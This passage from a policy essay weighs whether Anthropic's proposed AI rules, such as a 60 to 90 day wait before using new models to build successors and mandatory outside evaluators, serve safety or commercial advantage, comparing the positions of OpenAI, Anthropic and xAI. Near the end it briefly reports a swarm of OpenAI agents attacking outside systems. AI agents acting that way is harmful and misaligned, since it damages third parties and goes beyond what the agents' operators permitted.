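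| Outsiders check that every lab complies | Welcome only if it burdens rivals more | Essential, since relief depends on rivals' compliance |
| Effect on close rivals' profits | They fall | They rise |

Amodei's proposal that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one is the best evidence that Anthropic would accept a rule that hurts it more than its rivals. As the earlier example showed, such a wait delays a lab more when its new model is more useful for research. So if the leader has the most useful models, the wait delays it more than its rivals, and its lead shrinks.

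Delays also cost far more than paperwork. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, a six-week delay costs about $1.2 billion in sales, more than twenty times the $50 million assumed above for compliance. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh, and has begun to wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026)).

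The gap between Anthropic's own 14-day wait and the proposed mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days seems to fit the race explanation. A company that fears losing ground will wait briefly by itself and much longer if its rivals must wait too. A cynic could answer that waiting 14 days is a small sacrifice and that Congress may never pass the longer requirement. That answer would be less convincing if Anthropic kept extending its own wait while its rivals had none.

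Other parts of the plan could favour Anthropic. Parekh reports that Amodei would rather block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards than cap the computing power used for research. That approach rewards the company with the best safeguards, which Anthropic presumably expects to be. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every lab's schedule slips by the same amount, the leading lab keeps its lead and can sell each model for longer before a better one appears.

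Anthropic has invited outside evaluators into its offices and asks for a law that would put them in every frontier lab. Its framework would also have the government rate evaluators and sometimes assign them at random, to keep companies from picking lenient ones. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have less reason to make evaluators harder to influence. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could run the assessments itself because there are only about five frontier labs, which might be faster and more independent.

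Amodei also says that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, even though large incumbents have the most to gain from that protection.

Anthropic's record on state laws is less consistent. In its June framework, it said Congress should override them only narrowly, and only after passing rules at least as strict as the strongest in the framework. The bill it drafted for Congress went further. In a post on 7 December, which 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech, 2026) published in Chinese translation, Amodei conceded that the bill's provisions on state law were too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a finished bill. He promised the company would support federal law mainly as a floor.

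An attempt to override state laws fits an ordinary wish for lighter regulation better than it fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, since a patchwork of 50 laws would burden small companies most. That wish may explain much of the industry's record, including OpenAI's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the consensus behind the recent state bills to governments and companies influencing each other. Companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so laws requiring these frameworks added little to the leading companies' costs.

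### What the timing suggests

OpenAI's shift on regulation is hard to explain as an attempt to ease competitive pressure. It asked for licensing in 2023, when it had a clear lead, and opposed binding rules in 2024 and 2025 as its rivals caught up. The race models predict the reverse, because evenly matched firms gain the most from a shared minimum standard. A leader trying to protect its position, however, would ask for licences early and lose interest once capable rivals could get them too. Politics may also explain the change, since the Trump administration was hostile to AI regulation and OpenAI needed its help with power plants and chips.

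Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, toward stronger regulation. In 2024, when it was well behind OpenAI in sales, it was lukewarm about SB 1047. By late 2026 it led the race and wanted the government to be able to stop training runs. Amodei says the danger had become clear, first from the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview and then when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. But Anthropic's commercial position improved over the same period, and a leading company has more to gain from a rule that keeps competitors from catching up. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the danger or the commercial advantage changed Anthropic's position.

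Musk's support for SB 1047 is hard to explain as regulatory capture, because xAI was then a young challenger and the bill would have covered the models it was planning. But a firm that is behind may still favor a rule that slows the leader, and Musk was suing OpenAI at the time.

Share prices could in principle settle part of the question, as economists hoped they would for cotton dust. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei published his November essay, so investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company. But the supporter gains under both explanations, so the useful comparison is with its closest rivals. Their shares should fall if the rules would raise their costs and rise if the rules would make the race less destructive. However, OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and Google, Meta and Microsoft earn most of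 their money from other businesses, so their share prices would show little either way.
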